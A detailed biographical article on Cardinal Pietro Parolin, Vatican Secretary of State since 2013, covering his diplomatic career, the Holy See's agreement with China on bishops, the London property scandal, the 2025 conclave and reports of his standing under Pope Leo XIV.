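# Cardinal Pietro Parolin: Vatican diplomat and Secretary of State since 2013

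## Who is Pietro Parolin, and how did he rise through the Vatican's diplomatic service?

Pietro Parolin (born 17 January 1955) is an Italian cardinal and the Secretary of State of the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church. He has held the post since 15 October 2013, first under Pope Francis and now under Pope Leo XIV. The Secretary of State directs the pope's own secretariat and oversees his diplomacy. Journalists tend to liken the job to a prime minister's, as in Vatican Radio's *Pope appoints Archbishop Pietro Parolin as new Vatican Secretary of State* (2013). Unlike a prime minister, Parolin has no parliament or voters behind him and serves only the pope, who can replace him at will. Under the Holy See's *Praedicate Evangelium* (2022), Francis's law on the Roman Curia (the departments through which the pope governs the Church), he also loses the office automatically when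 the papacy falls vacant.

Nearly all of his working life has gone into the diplomatic service he now heads, which is an unusual one.

### The Holy See and its diplomats

People use "the Vatican" to mean both Vatican City and the Holy See. Vatican City is a territory within Rome, created in 1929 by the Lateran Treaty between the Holy See and Italy. The Holy See is far older and consists of the pope and the offices that govern with him. It has legal personality, so it can sign treaties and exchange ambassadors as the equal of a state. In *Our History*, the Holy See's mission to the United Nations calls the territory "almost a pedestal" for this larger authority. Foreign governments have diplomatic relations with the Holy See rather than with Vatican City, and 184 states had such relations in January 2026, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Informative Note on the diplomatic relations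 of the Holy See* (2026).

A nuncio is the pope's ambassador to a state and his representative to the Catholic Church in that country. Canon law lists separate duties for each role. The nuncio reports to Rome on the condition of the local Church, supports its bishops and sends in the names of candidates for bishop. He also handles relations between the Church and the government, including drafting treaties. Archbishop Salvatore Pennacchio, who runs the school where nuncios train, compared the role to "a train track with two parallel rails" in Jersey Catholic's *The pope’s school for diplomats marks its 325th anniversary*. The job is harder when a government is quarrelling with the country's bishops, because the nuncio has to defend the bishops while keeping the government talking.

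The diplomatic service belongs to the Secretariat of State in Rome, which has three sections. The Section for General Affairs, led by an official called the Substitute, handles the pope's daily business, drafts his documents and coordinates the rest of the Curia. The Section for Relations with States and International Organizations deals with governments, negotiates treaties and represents the Holy See at international bodies. It must also approve any statement on international affairs that another Vatican department wants to publish. The Section for Diplomatic Personnel looks after the diplomats, including their training and living conditions.

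Parolin directs all three. The Vatican's equivalent of a foreign minister is the *Secretary for Relations with States*, who works under the *Secretary of State*. Paul Gallagher, a British archbishop, has been Secretary for Relations with States since 2014, according to the Australian foreign ministry's *The Holy See country brief*.

### From Vicenza to Mexico City

Parolin comes from Schiavon, in the province of Vicenza in northern Italy. He entered the Vicenza seminary at 14 and became a priest on 27 April 1980, according to his official biography, the Holy See Press Office's *Parolin Card. Pietro*. He then served briefly as a parish assistant, according to InfoVaticana's *Cardenal Pietro Parolin*, before graduate study in canon law. He seemed headed for a diocesan tribunal that dealt with family matters. Rome summoned him instead, Edward Pentin reported in *A Look at Archbishop Parolin’s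 Diplomatic Record* for the National Catholic Register in September 2013.

In 1983 he entered the Pontifical Ecclesiastical Academy, the pope's school for diplomats. Pope Clement XI founded it in 1701, at first for the sons of noble families. It now takes young priests from dioceses all over the world who already have a theological education and some parish experience. The curriculum covers law, history, politics, economics and languages, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Reform of the Pontifical Ecclesiastical Academy* (2025). Francis revised the programme that year, so Parolin studied under an older one. The school is small, with 37 priests from 28 countries in training in 2026, according to Jersey Catholic. Its graduates include five popes and eight Secretaries of State, most recently Parolin.

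Parolin earned his degree in canon law at the Pontifical Gregorian University in 1986 and joined the diplomatic service on 1 July that year, aged 31. His first posting was to the nunciature (the papal embassy) in Nigeria, where he stayed until 1989 and saw first-hand the difficulties between Christians and Muslims.

Parolin next served in Mexico, from 1989 to 1992. When he arrived, the Mexican state did not legally recognize the Catholic Church and had no diplomatic relations with the Holy See. Both changed in 1992. Parolin contributed to the recognition and to the opening of relations, according to a profile in Inside the Vatican, and Pentin also says he worked on relations between the two governments. It is hard to judge how large his role was, because he had only three years' service at the start and his official biography lists the posting without describing his work.

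He then spent ten years at headquarters, where, according to Pentin, he handled Spain, Andorra, Italy and San Marino. From 2000 he also worked with Bishop Attilio Nicora to implement the 1984 revision of the Holy See's concordat (a treaty on the Church's position in a country) with Italy, particularly the parts about military chaplaincy.

### Undersecretary, 2002–2009

On 30 November 2002 Parolin became Undersecretary for Relations with States, a post that reporters usually translate as deputy foreign minister. Under *Pastor Bonus*, the 1988 law on the Curia that Francis later replaced, his section handled relations with states, concordats, and representation at international meetings. This work required the undersecretary to travel a great deal at the head of delegations, often to governments with which the Holy See had unresolved issues.

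Parolin's negotiations with Vietnam are the best documented. The Holy See had no diplomatic relations with the country's Communist government, and the two had been at odds for decades over Church property seized by the Communists and the appointment of Church personnel (Vatican Radio, 2012). Parolin led a delegation there every year, according to America's *Pope Names Vatican Diplomat as Secretary of State*. In January 2007 Pope Benedict XVI received the Vietnamese prime minister, Nguyen Tan Dung, at the Vatican, the first such meeting in decades according to The Christian Century's *Vatican strengthens ties with Vietnam but not with China* (2007). Parolin spent a week in Vietnam in June 2008. AsiaNews (2008) reported that one of the main results was a decision to set up a joint working group on how and when to normalise relations.

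He co-chaired the group's first meeting in Hanoi on 16 and 17 February 2009 with Nguyen Quoc Cuong, a deputy foreign minister. The Holy See Press Office's *Comunicato congiunto del primo incontro del gruppo di lavoro congiunto Viêt Nam* (2009) shows what each side wanted. Cuong asked for the Church to help build the nation. Parolin acknowledged progress in the country's religious life, said that the Church would not pursue political purposes through its religious activities, and added that its teaching invites Catholics to be good citizens. He hoped that goodwill and dialogue could settle the "remaining unsolved matters". He gave a lot of reassurance in return for a second meeting without a date, particularly after a year in which, as AsiaNews (2009) noted, tension with the authorities had made life harder for Vietnamese Catholics. According to a US embassy cable published by WikiLeaks, he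 also raised the possibility of a papal visit that year, which never took place.

When Parolin left the job in August 2009, the Holy See and Vietnam had a standing forum for talks but no diplomatic relations, and the property dispute was unresolved. His successor, Ettore Balestrero, co-chaired the second meeting in June 2010, according to the Holy See's *Comunicato della Segreteria di Stato* (2010). Vietnam later accepted a papal representative who lived outside the country, and Cindy Wooden (2014), in *Meet the Cardinals*, traced that step to the talks Parolin had led.

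The Holy See did have a treaty with Israel, the Fundamental Agreement of 1993, but the two sides had postponed its financial part and never finished it. The Church wanted Israel to reconfirm its historical tax exemptions and agree on rules protecting its property, especially the holy sites, according to AsiaNews' *Holy See-Israel delegation speeds up work ahead of pope's visit*. It also wanted back property it had lost over the years. The commission negotiating these issues went five years without a plenary session, a meeting led by senior officials from both foreign ministries. Parolin led the Holy See's side when plenary sessions resumed on 21 May 2007, Catholic News Agency (2007) reported.

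After the December 2007 session, the Holy See (2007) admitted that the talks had been cordial but had brought no particularly significant advance. On 18 December 2008 Parolin took a delegation of ten to the Israeli foreign ministry. According to the joint statement, the Holy See Press Office's *Comunicato congiunto sulla riunione della plenaria della commissione bilaterale permanente* (2008), the two sides pledged to speed up the talks and scheduled four working-level meetings before another plenary in April. The obvious reason for the hurry was that people in the region expected Benedict XVI to visit in May 2009.

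The negotiators did not reach an agreement in time for the pope's visit. Their plenary on 30 April 2009, which Parolin again chaired for the Holy See, recorded "significant progress", AsiaNews (2009) reported. More than four years later, Pentin still described the agreement as unsigned. Parolin's achievement by 2009 was that a previously stalled commission was meeting regularly again. His official biography also credits him with helping to reopen dialogue between Israelis and Palestinians. The concrete part of that claim is that he led the Vatican delegation to the 2007 peace conference in Annapolis, Maryland.

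China matters most to Parolin's later career, but his early role in relations with Beijing is also the hardest to establish. The Holy See has diplomatic relations with Taiwan and none with Beijing. In 2006, Beijing repeated that dialogue required the Vatican to break with Taiwan and stay out of China's internal affairs, in which it included the ordination of bishops (AsiaNews 2006). The Holy See could accept a break with Taiwan, but it would not give up control over the appointment of bishops. Catholic law reserves that power to the pope, while in China the state-controlled Catholic Patriotic Association chose and ordained bishops by its own procedures.

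Parolin took much the same line in private, if American diplomats reported him correctly in three cables that WikiLeaks published. In a 2005 cable, he said the Holy See would cut its ties with Taiwan as soon as Beijing moved towards formal relations. That August he saw signs that Beijing might eventually accept an official Vatican presence short of a nuncio, and he insisted that any such envoy be free to speak to "whomever he wants". By January 2007 he sounded less hopeful. He told a visiting US official that the real problem was the Patriotic Association, and he predicted a long and complicated path.

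Profiles from the time of his promotion give Parolin much of the credit for the contacts with Beijing. Pentin writes that he visited China twice and helped to re-establish direct contact in 2005, and Inside the Vatican says he led the delegation in confidential negotiations. That may well be right, but it needs some qualification. The 2005 talks were not the first, since an article from that year, reposted as WWRN's *Beijing and the Vatican edge closer*, counted them as the fourth informal series in ten years. Parolin also did not make every trip. The Taipei Times (2006) reported that the envoys who went to Beijing in June 2006 were Archbishop Claudio Celli and Monsignor Gianfranco Rota Graziosi. Joint communiqués name Parolin in connection with Vietnam and Israel, but the China talks were secret, and the claims about them rest on what people told reporters.

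The changes in relations between Beijing and Rome by 2009 were modest and reversible. Beijing had tolerated quiet consultation with Rome over new bishops for some years, but in 2006 it went ahead with several ordinations that the pope had not approved. It resumed consultation in 2007, and all five bishops ordained that year had the Holy See's approval, according to *Bishop Ordinations in 2007 Return to Holy See Involvement* (2008), by the CECC, a US government commission. Benedict XVI also wrote a long-awaited letter to Chinese Catholics in June 2007. The two sides reached no agreement on bishops until 2018, when Parolin was Secretary of State. Long before that, as undersecretary, he had suggested trying the compromise with Vietnam in China, describing it as "not ideal, but it's a way to take a step forward", as the Catholic Herald later quoted him.

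Parolin also worked on arms control in these years. In September 2006 he told the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty "must not be allowed to be weakened". Pentin also cites unnamed diplomatic sources who thought Parolin and the British embassy to the Holy See were largely responsible for Iran's release of 15 British navy personnel in April 2007. Pentin's article deserves some caution, since its list of the Holy See's achievements during Parolin's time as undersecretary includes help with a crisis in Zaire, a country that had dropped that name in 1997, five years before he got the job.

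### Venezuela and the call back to Rome

On 17 August 2009 Benedict XVI made Parolin nuncio to Venezuela and an archbishop, and on 12 September the pope himself ordained him bishop. Parolin was leading an embassy for the first time, and the post was difficult. President Hugo Chávez was pressing ahead with what he called a socialist revolution, and relations between his government and the country's bishops were bad. In 2010, amid this quarrel, Chávez ordered a review of Venezuela's ties with the Vatican.

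In the January 2007 conversation with the visiting US official, before his posting to Venezuela, Parolin expressed concern about the country, regretted that its opposition was not united, and remarked that the Church generally prefers to avoid confrontation. That last remark fits what little is known of his four years in Caracas. Pentin cites unnamed people who gave his diplomacy part of the credit for relations getting no worse before Chávez died on 5 March 2013. The claim is hard to test, because no one can know how relations would have gone without him. But the ties survived the review, and he was still in his post when Francis called him to Rome.

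The call came early in the new papacy. Francis, elected in March 2013, accepted the resignation of Cardinal Tarcisio Bertone on 31 August and named Parolin to succeed him from 15 October, in an announcement carried by the Vatican Information Service (2013). Parolin was 58. That made him the youngest Secretary of State since Eugenio Pacelli, the future Pius XII, who got the job in 1930 at 53, as National Catholic Register's *Pope Francis Names Archbishop Parolin Secretary of State* noted. (Some profiles have 59 and 1929. Parolin did not turn 59 until January 2014, and Pacelli took office in February 1930.)

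Bertone's record explains much of why Francis chose Parolin. Bertone had come to the post in 2006 from the archdiocese of Genoa, with no background in diplomacy and few languages, and many in Rome felt that he was out of his depth, above all during the "Vatileaks" scandal over leaked papal documents. Francis consulted widely before replacing him, including with Bertone and his predecessor, Cardinal Angelo Sodano. He then chose Parolin, a career diplomat who spoke four languages and had spent 17 years at the Secretariat. The magazine America called the choice a return to a longstanding tradition by a pope who had not been afraid to break with convention. It also reported that many observers of the planned Curia reform had suggested that the role of Secretary of State itself might change. The role was so broad that the press, at least, had often blamed Bertone when things went wrong.

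## What did he do as Secretary of State under Pope Francis?

Parolin ran the Holy See's diplomacy from 15 October 2013 until Francis died in April 2025. Francis made him a cardinal on 22 February 2014 and brought him into the Council of Cardinals, a small group that advised the pope on governing the Church and reforming the Curia. On 26 June 2018, according to the Holy See Press Office, Francis raised him to the order of bishops, the most senior of the three ranks of cardinal, which is why he presided over the 2025 conclave. Most of his critics object to the agreement on appointing bishops that the Holy See signed with China in September 2018.

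### The agreement with China

Since the 1950s Chinese Catholics have lived in two communities. One worships in churches registered with the state, under bishops whom the Catholic Patriotic Association accepts. The other worships underground, out of loyalty to the pope, and its clergy have risked prison. According to DW's *China, Vatican extend deal on bishop appointments* (2022), the agreement was meant to ease this divide. The two communities were never fully separate, because many state-approved bishops had quietly obtained the pope's recognition as well. The few who had not were Rome's most serious problem. Under Church law, a bishop who accepts ordination without the pope's mandate incurs excommunication.

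On 22 September 2018 in Beijing, the Holy See and China signed a provisional agreement on the appointment of bishops. Parolin directed the policy but did not sign the document. Antoine Camilleri, who held Parolin's old job of undersecretary, signed it with Wang Chao, a Chinese deputy foreign minister, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Communiqué concerning the signing of a Provisional Agreement* (2018). In a statement that day, which AsiaNews' *Card Parolin on the importance of the agreement* (2018) carried in full, Parolin said the Holy See's aim was pastoral. Francis had just readmitted the bishops ordained without a papal mandate, so Parolin could announce that "for the first time all the Bishops in China are in communion" with the pope.

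Neither side has published the text. Vatican News (2020) explained that the parties had agreed to keep it confidential because it was experimental, a reason that has weakened since 2018 because the agreement has been renewed three times. Outsiders have to piece the procedure together from press reports and officials' remarks, which do not quite match. According to The Catholic Spirit's *Vatican signs provisional agreement with China on naming bishops*, a diocese elects a candidate, Beijing examines the result, and the government then sends a name to Rome. The National Catholic Reporter described the government making the proposal after taking advice from the Chinese bishops' conference and local Catholics. Light of Truth reported that observers understood the pope would choose from three names.

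The number of names matters because a pope can choose among three but can only accept or veto one. Francis insisted to reporters in 2018 that "the appointment is by the pope", which is consistent with either version. In both, the pope considers only candidates the government has approved.

China's own regulations add to the doubt. According to the National Catholic Register's *Vatican Not Mentioned in China's New Rules on Bishop Appointments*, rules on clergy that took effect in May 2021 have the Patriotic Association select candidates for bishop and the state-run bishops' conference approve and consecrate them, with no mention of Rome. The rules do not necessarily cancel the secret agreement, but a local official who followed them would have no reason to wait for the pope's approval.

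The parties extended the agreement for two years in October 2020, as the Holy See Press Office's *Communiqué on the extension of the Provisional Agreement* (2020) announced, and for another two in October 2022. In October 2024 they extended it a third time, for four years, America (2024) reported. It runs until October 2028 and is still officially provisional.

#### The case against it

Cardinal Joseph Zen, the retired bishop of Hong Kong, has argued most forcefully against the agreement and has directed much of his criticism at Parolin personally. He argues mainly that the pope's final say over bishops is worth little if Beijing chooses the candidates, because a Communist government that wants an obedient Church will propose obedient men. The pope can reject a candidate, but he cannot get a better one that way, and each refusal leaves a diocese without a bishop.

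Zen also saw the agreement as a betrayal of the Catholics who had suffered most for their loyalty to Rome. Before the signing, the Vatican asked two bishops it recognized as legitimate to step aside. One was Guo Xijin, and the magazine America quoted a priest of his diocese who nevertheless welcomed the agreement because he thought dialogue was better than confrontation. Zen excused Francis, who in his view did not know the Chinese Communist Party, but blamed Parolin, who he thought should have known it after so many years at the Secretariat. In 2018 he said of Parolin, "He believes in diplomacy, not in our faith."

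Other critics have cited evidence that emerged after Zen first objected. Human Rights Watch (2024) said that the Vatican had never used its veto, even after Beijing broke the agreement by appointing bishops on its own in 2022 and 2023. This is hard to verify because a private refusal would leave no public trace. Giangravé (2022) reported the complaint that the deal limits the Vatican's ability to condemn human rights abuses. Some local officials have also made false claims about the agreement and used it to press clergy into registering with the state, according to Asialink's *Pope Leo's China test*. Because the text is secret, parish priests cannot check what Rome agreed to. Parolin's department tried to help in June 2019 by suggesting that clergy who registered add a written reservation, accepting the state's principles only so far as Catholic doctrine allows.

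#### Parolin's defence, and the appointments

Parolin answered Zen early in 2018, before the signing. He said that no one could claim to be the only interpreter of what is good for Chinese Catholics, and that any sacrifice asked of them was for the good of the Church and not "the price of a political exchange."

He made his fullest defence of the agreement with Beijing in a speech in Milan on 3 October 2020, which The Independent called the Holy See's most authoritative reply to its critics. He argued that Francis had not broken with his predecessors, since popes as far back as Pius XII had tried to reopen a dialogue with Beijing, and he said Benedict XVI had approved the draft agreement. Catholic News Agency (2020) reported that he called the agreement "only a starting point" and wanted to extend it on a trial basis to see whether it was useful.

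Zen denied that Benedict had approved the draft, and accused Parolin of lying and of manipulating Francis. Cardinal Giovanni Battista Re, the dean of the College of Cardinals, had made the same claim as Parolin in February 2020. But the Holy See has published neither the draft nor the final text, so even if Benedict did approve a draft, outsiders cannot tell how closely it resembles the agreement Camilleri signed.

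What about the appointments themselves? The two sides had named and installed only six bishops under the agreement by October 2022, according to the National Catholic Reporter, which also reported that Parolin counted the regularization of seven bishops among its achievements. Human Rights Watch put the number of agreed appointments at ten by October 2024, when dozens of China's 90-odd dioceses still had no bishop. (The Catholic Herald (2025) wrote of a burst of appointments in 2024 that outnumbered those of all the previous years together, which is difficult to square with the other two counts.)

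In April 2023 the Chinese authorities transferred Bishop Shen Bin to Shanghai, the country's most prominent diocese, without the pope's consent. The Holy See protested in unusually harsh terms, but Francis approved the transfer three months later. Parolin said at the time that the pope had acted for the good of the diocese. In May 2024 Shen Bin and Parolin both spoke at a conference in Rome. After Francis died and before a new pope was elected, Beijing went ahead with an auxiliary bishop for Shanghai and a bishop for Xinxiang. Human Rights Watch (2025) noted this when it called on Leo XIV to review the agreement.

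On this record, Parolin can fairly say that the agreement ended the open split among the bishops and gave the pope a part in most new appointments. But it has not given the pope a way to stop an appointment that Beijing is determined to make. Zen predicted something close to this, though he has not shown that the pope would have had more influence without an agreement. In 2006, when there was no agreement, Beijing ordained bishops on its own.

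Leo XIV has kept the arrangement. He approved a new bishop for Chifeng in June 2026, according to The Catholic Herald's *Leo approves new Chinese bishop in line with China-Vatican deal*. *Cardinal Parolin confirms Pope Leo’s approval of China bishop appointments* (Limbu, 2026) reported that Parolin told journalists in Rome on 5 November 2026 that nothing had changed and that Leo had assented to the appointments. Asked about Archbishop Gallagher's recent remarks on the agreement's imperfections, Parolin replied, "Of course, all agreements are imperfect," and said the task was to improve this one. He was attending a conference on the centenary of the first six Chinese bishops whom Pius XI consecrated. The charity Aid to the Church in Need was pointing to growing persecution of Chinese Christians at the time, according to Angelus News' *Centennial of Chinese bishops highlights tension over sinicization,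 Rome ties* (2026).

### Cuba, Venezuela and Ukraine

Francis's best-known diplomatic success came early in his papacy, on 17 December 2014, when Barack Obama and Raúl Castro announced that the United States and Cuba would restore diplomatic relations. The two governments had started secret talks themselves in 2013. Francis wrote to both presidents in the summer of 2014 and urged them to settle their differences. In October, as the two delegations neared an agreement, Parolin moderated a meeting between them at the Vatican. The American and Cuban negotiators worked out the terms, and Parolin acted as a host whom both governments trusted.

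Vatican mediation in Venezuela went worse, although Parolin knew the country from his four years there as nuncio. In April 2014, after two months of deadly protests, President Nicolás Maduro's government asked for Parolin by name as a "good faith witness" to talks with the opposition. When the Vatican joined a new round of talks in October 2016, Francis's envoys, chiefly Archbishop Claudio Celli, represented it in Caracas. On 1 December 2016, Parolin wrote to both sides asking for a way to bring in food and medicine, an electoral timetable, the restoration of parliament's powers and the release of political prisoners. These were largely the opposition's demands, and the letter is the clearest case of Parolin giving up some of his neutrality as a mediator. Maduro conceded nothing in response. Leading government figures attacked the letter, the opposition refused to continue without progress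 on its contents, and the talks collapsed.

In August 2017 he became the first Secretary of State in 19 years to visit Moscow. He met President Vladimir Putin, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov, and Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church. The fighting in eastern Ukraine was on the agenda, but the trip brought no breakthrough on it.

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Parolin issued a statement that did not name Putin and said there was still room for negotiation. By May he was more definite, saying that Ukraine had a right to armed defence against aggression and that supplying it with weapons could be morally legitimate. He at times took a firmer position than the pope. In March 2024, after Francis caused an uproar by speaking of the courage to raise the white flag and negotiate, Parolin told an Italian newspaper that the aggressor had to stop first.

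In 2023 Francis gave the main peace mission for Ukraine to Cardinal Matteo Zuppi, the archbishop of Bologna, rather than to Parolin. Zuppi travelled to Kyiv, Moscow, Washington and Beijing and worked mostly on the return of Ukrainian children and prisoners. Parolin made his first official visit to Ukraine since the invasion only in July 2024, when he closed a pilgrimage and met the country's leaders.

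### The London property

Parolin approved one transaction in the Secretariat of State's disastrous investment in a London building and asked for a loan to pay for another, so he appears in the resulting criminal case, but prosecutors never charged him.

In 2013 and 2014, around the time Parolin arrived, the Secretariat put $200.5 million, about a third of its available funds, into a speculative fund linked to the financier Raffaele Mincione. The Vatican City State Tribunal (2023) found that it did so at the behest of Angelo Becciu, then the Substitute. Some of the money went into a former commercial building at 60 Sloane Avenue in Chelsea. By the time the Secretariat owned the building outright, it had invested about €350 million.

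In November 2018 the Secretariat wanted to leave Mincione's fund and take over the building, so it used another broker, Gianluigi Torzi. Vatican News' *Documents and testimony contained in request for indictments* (2021) describes how prosecutors thought the deal went wrong. Torzi's company had 31,000 shares. The Secretariat received 30,000 non-voting shares and Torzi kept the 1,000 voting shares, which gave him control of a building the Vatican had paid for. Monsignor Alberto Perlasca, the official in charge of investments, signed the contracts on 22 November without his superiors' authorization.

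Parolin approved the contract three days later. At the foot of a memorandum, he wrote that he was in favour of concluding it and had been assured that it was valid and transparent and posed no risk to the Vatican's reputation. The memorandum, co-written by a lawyer working for Torzi, did not mention the two kinds of shares. Prosecutors concluded that nobody had properly informed Parolin of the contract's legal effects. They treated him as one of the people deceived, and the documents support them. But he also agreed to a very large transaction based on a memorandum and a conversation the evening before. In 2019 the Secretariat paid Torzi €15 million to give up his shares.

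On 4 March 2019, Parolin wrote to the president of the Vatican Bank to ask for €150 million to pay off the building's mortgage, according to Religion News Service's *Cardinal Parolin asked Vatican bank for loan*. He called the Secretariat's foreign investments "valid". The Pillar read the letter as pressure on the bank and noted that Parolin sat on the bank's supervisory board at the time. The National Catholic Register did not consider the letter conclusive evidence of wrongdoing, since by then the Vatican owned the property and was trying to limit its losses. Parolin had also said in meetings that the pope approved of the loan, according to documents cited by Catholic News Agency.

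The bank's director general, Gian Franco Mammì, stopped the loan and complained to the prosecutors, who then opened the criminal investigation. When journalists asked Parolin about the investment in October 2019, he called it "rather opaque" and did not mention his request. The letter later came out in the Italian newspaper Domani. In a separate English court case, a witness statement for the Vatican described his role in the deal as "peripheral", according to *UK court orders Vatican to turn over messages between Parolin, Peña Parra*. That description fits his role in the original investment but not in the attempt to rescue it.

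Because of the affair, Parolin's department lost its financial independence. At the end of 2020, Francis transferred the Secretariat's investments to APSA, the office that manages the Holy See's property. Estimates of the loss vary widely. Prosecutors at one point spoke of more than €100 million on the building, and later of €217 million for the fraud and extortion together, as *Trial testimony* reported.

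Ten people went on trial, and the Secretariat of State took part as an injured party. On 16 December 2023, after 86 hearings, the tribunal convicted nine of them on at least some charges. It sentenced Becciu to five and a half years in prison for embezzlement and fraud, some of it unrelated to the London deal, and ordered the defendants to pay more than €200 million in damages. All nine maintained their innocence and appealed.

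The appeal has gone badly for the prosecution. On 17 March 2026 the appeals court found that prosecutors had withheld evidence from the defence, and that a decree by which Francis had widened their powers had no effect because he never published it. Winfield (2026), in *Vatican appeals tribunal declares mistrial in 'trial of the century' against cardinal*, described the result as a mistrial. The court's term was "relative nullity", which OSV News noted does not completely overturn the legal effects of the 2023 judgment. Part of the trial must be repeated. At the latest hearing, on 29 October 2026, the judges sat for eleven minutes and scheduled four sessions for 26 to 29 January 2027, according to InfoVaticana's *El tribunal de apelación vaticano aplaza a enero de 2027* (2026). Those sessions will cover only preliminary questions, above all whether prosecutors have now handed over the complete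 file.

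## What happened to him in the 2025 conclave, and where does he stand under Pope Leo XIV?

Parolin's term as Secretary of State ended when Francis died on 21 April 2025, because the office lapses at the end of each papacy. Just over two weeks later, Parolin presided over the conclave, which many commentators thought he might win. The cardinals elected Robert Prevost, who became Leo XIV and kept Parolin as Secretary of State.

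### The conclave

Parolin presided over the conclave because he was the highest-ranking cardinal bishop under 80, the age limit for voting, according to Wooden's *Cardinal Parolin, top aide to Pope Francis, has key role in conclave*. The dean of the College of Cardinals, Giovanni Battista Re, would normally have presided, but he was 91, and the vice-dean, Leonardo Sandri, was also too old. Parolin had to administer the oath of secrecy to the other electors in the Sistine Chapel on 7 May and, once a candidate had more than two-thirds of the votes, ask him whether he accepted and what name he wanted. These duties are ceremonial and gave Parolin no control over the result.

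Parolin had been near the top of journalists' lists of possible popes for years. Since 2013 he had helped coordinate almost everything the Vatican did, and Wooden thought he had probably dealt with the other electors more than anyone else in the chapel. He was also used to standing in for a pope, as he did when Francis was too ill to attend the 2023 climate summit in Dubai.

The Vatican correspondent John Allen (2025), in *'Papabile' of the Day* (a *papabile* is a possible pope), compared the moment with March 1939, when Europe was close to war and the cardinals elected Eugenio Pacelli, a veteran diplomat and the dead pope's Secretary of State. Allen counted Parolin among the few cardinals who could hold their own in talks with Donald Trump, Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin. He also thought Parolin might suit electors who wanted much of the substance of Francis's papacy with fewer shocks. Parolin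 had encouraged that view in April 2024, when he said that Francis's reforms could not be reversed, though some might take other forms.

His record on the questions that divide Catholics did not put him clearly in either camp. In 2015 he called the Irish vote for same-sex marriage "a defeat for humanity", according to InfoVaticana. In 2017 he signed, on Francis's behalf, the order that gave official standing to a papal letter allowing some divorced and remarried Catholics to receive the sacraments. The following January he went further, saying that *Amoris Laetitia*, Francis's document on the family, called for a "paradigm shift" in pastoral work.

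Pacelli's election in 1939 is a weak precedent because Secretaries of State rarely become pope. Allen pointed out that the last one before Pacelli was Clement IX in 1667. In Allen's view, the holder of the job becomes too closely identified with one pope and makes too many enemies to win two-thirds of the votes. Parolin had held the job for more than eleven years by the 2025 conclave.

He also had little experience as a pastor, having spent about two years as a parish assistant and never governed a diocese. Some cardinals may have wanted a pope who would denounce religious persecution more loudly, and Parolin generally avoided public denunciation. In Venezuela, he practiced what he called "positive neutrality", siding openly with neither Hugo Chávez nor the opposition while pressing for democracy and human rights. According to Allen, some Venezuelan Catholics and exiles thought the Vatican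 should have challenged Chávez more directly. Critics of the China agreement made a similar complaint.

The London property was another liability for Parolin. Allen wrote that he had "approved all the disputed transactions", which overstates his documented part, one contract and one loan request. But even that part gave a cardinal worried about the Vatican's finances reason enough to hesitate.

The cardinals elected Prevost on 8 May, the second day of the conclave. The public record cannot show how close Parolin came, because the ballot is secret and any count of his votes would have to come from someone who broke the oath Parolin had administered. *Il polverone su Parolin* (2026), in the Milan newspaper il Giornale, treats him as the man who lost the conclave but gives no vote figures.

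### Back in office

On 9 May, the day after his election, Leo asked the heads of the Curia's departments to continue in their posts until he decided otherwise. New popes commonly do this because replacing everyone at once would halt the Vatican's work. Parolin therefore returned to his job as Secretary of State, with no guarantee of how long he would keep it.

Parolin has remained Secretary of State beyond the usual transition period. Il Giornale noted in October 2026 that his predecessors Angelo Sodano and Tarcisio Bertone were already on their way out by the same point after a change of pope.

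Apart from the China agreement, the clearest example of Parolin speaking for the Holy See under Leo is his response to the Society of Saint Pius X, a traditionalist group long at odds with Rome. On 1 July 2026 the society consecrated four bishops in Écône, Switzerland, a day after Leo published a letter pleading with it to stop. Parolin told journalists that he felt "deep sorrow", Crux reported. He called the act schismatic in itself and said that excommunication would follow, though he did not know when or how.

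The same offence had split the bishops in China, and Parolin handled it similarly, stating the law without softening it but leaving room for talks. He said the society would have to accept the Second Vatican Council, the 1962–1965 assembly that modernized much of Catholic life, and hoped that earlier dialogue with the group could still lead to a solution.

### Reports that he has lost influence

In October 2026, eighteen months into Leo's papacy, several journalists began to ask whether Parolin still had the pope's confidence. Much of the material comes from an article Nico Spuntoni wrote for il Giornale on 18 October, which InfoVaticana's *Parolin, bajo la lupa* (2026) summarized the next day. Spuntoni wrote that there had never been a spark between the two men and listed several setbacks. Some are on the public record, and others rest on unnamed sources.

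The first was Russia, where Archbishop Paul Gallagher went on a delicate mission at the end of August, according to il Giornale. Parolin had made the trip himself in 2017. The newspaper described Gallagher as a good friend of the pope, but missions to foreign governments are his ordinary work as Secretary for Relations with States, under Parolin. Francis had bypassed Parolin more clearly when he gave the Ukraine mission to Cardinal Zuppi, who did not belong to the Secretariat of State. Compared with that, Leo's choice returned the work to Parolin's department, though not to Parolin himself.

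Il Giornale also reported that Parolin lost a dispute over the Domus Paulus VI, a Vatican property in central Rome that is to become a hotel. It said he strongly opposed leasing out the building and tried to freeze the deal in February. Leo approved it anyway because it would save on maintenance, as Francis had before him. The article identifies no source for Parolin's part in this. If the account is right, this was a fairly normal setback for a senior official.

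#### The election of the dean

On 9 October the Vatican announced that the cardinal bishops had elected Cardinal Luis Antonio Tagle, a Filipino who leads the Vatican's missionary department, to replace the 92-year-old Re as dean. Leo had approved the result the day before. According to *Cardinal Tagle elected dean of College of Cardinals* (Mares, 2026), Tagle was 69, and Parolin, at 71, was the only other cardinal bishop under 80, apart from the Eastern patriarchs who share the rank.

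The dean has no authority over the other cardinals, according to Catholic World Report's *Cardinal Tagle elected new dean of the College of Cardinals* (2026). His main duties come when a pope dies or resigns, and he serves a renewable five-year term. The practical consequence for Parolin is that Tagle would preside instead of him over any conclave held while Tagle was dean and under 80.

It is unclear whether Leo wanted to keep Parolin from becoming dean. A source told il Giornale that Re had passed on a preference "from above" for someone under 80, and that cardinals who thought of Parolin heard that he had "too many commitments". The newspaper also claimed that Parolin had wanted the post in 2025 and that Francis had refused him. None of this is on the record. The claims are consistent with Leo favouring Tagle, with whom he has close links according to The Catholic Herald's *Filipino Cardinal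 Tagle named as Dean of the College of Cardinals* (2026), but equally with cardinals not wanting to give a second office to a man who already runs the Secretariat of State.

#### "Readjusting" the pontificate

A few days later Leo had surgery for lung cancer at the Gemelli hospital in Rome. On the evening of Thursday 15 October, journalists questioned Parolin at an event at the Iraqi embassy to the Holy See. He said he was worried but trusted the medical bulletins. According to il Giornale's *Parolin* (2026), he added that nobody could make predictions until the pope was back and the doctors had given their view. On that basis, he said, the pope "will readjust his pontificate, if it is necessary to readjust it".

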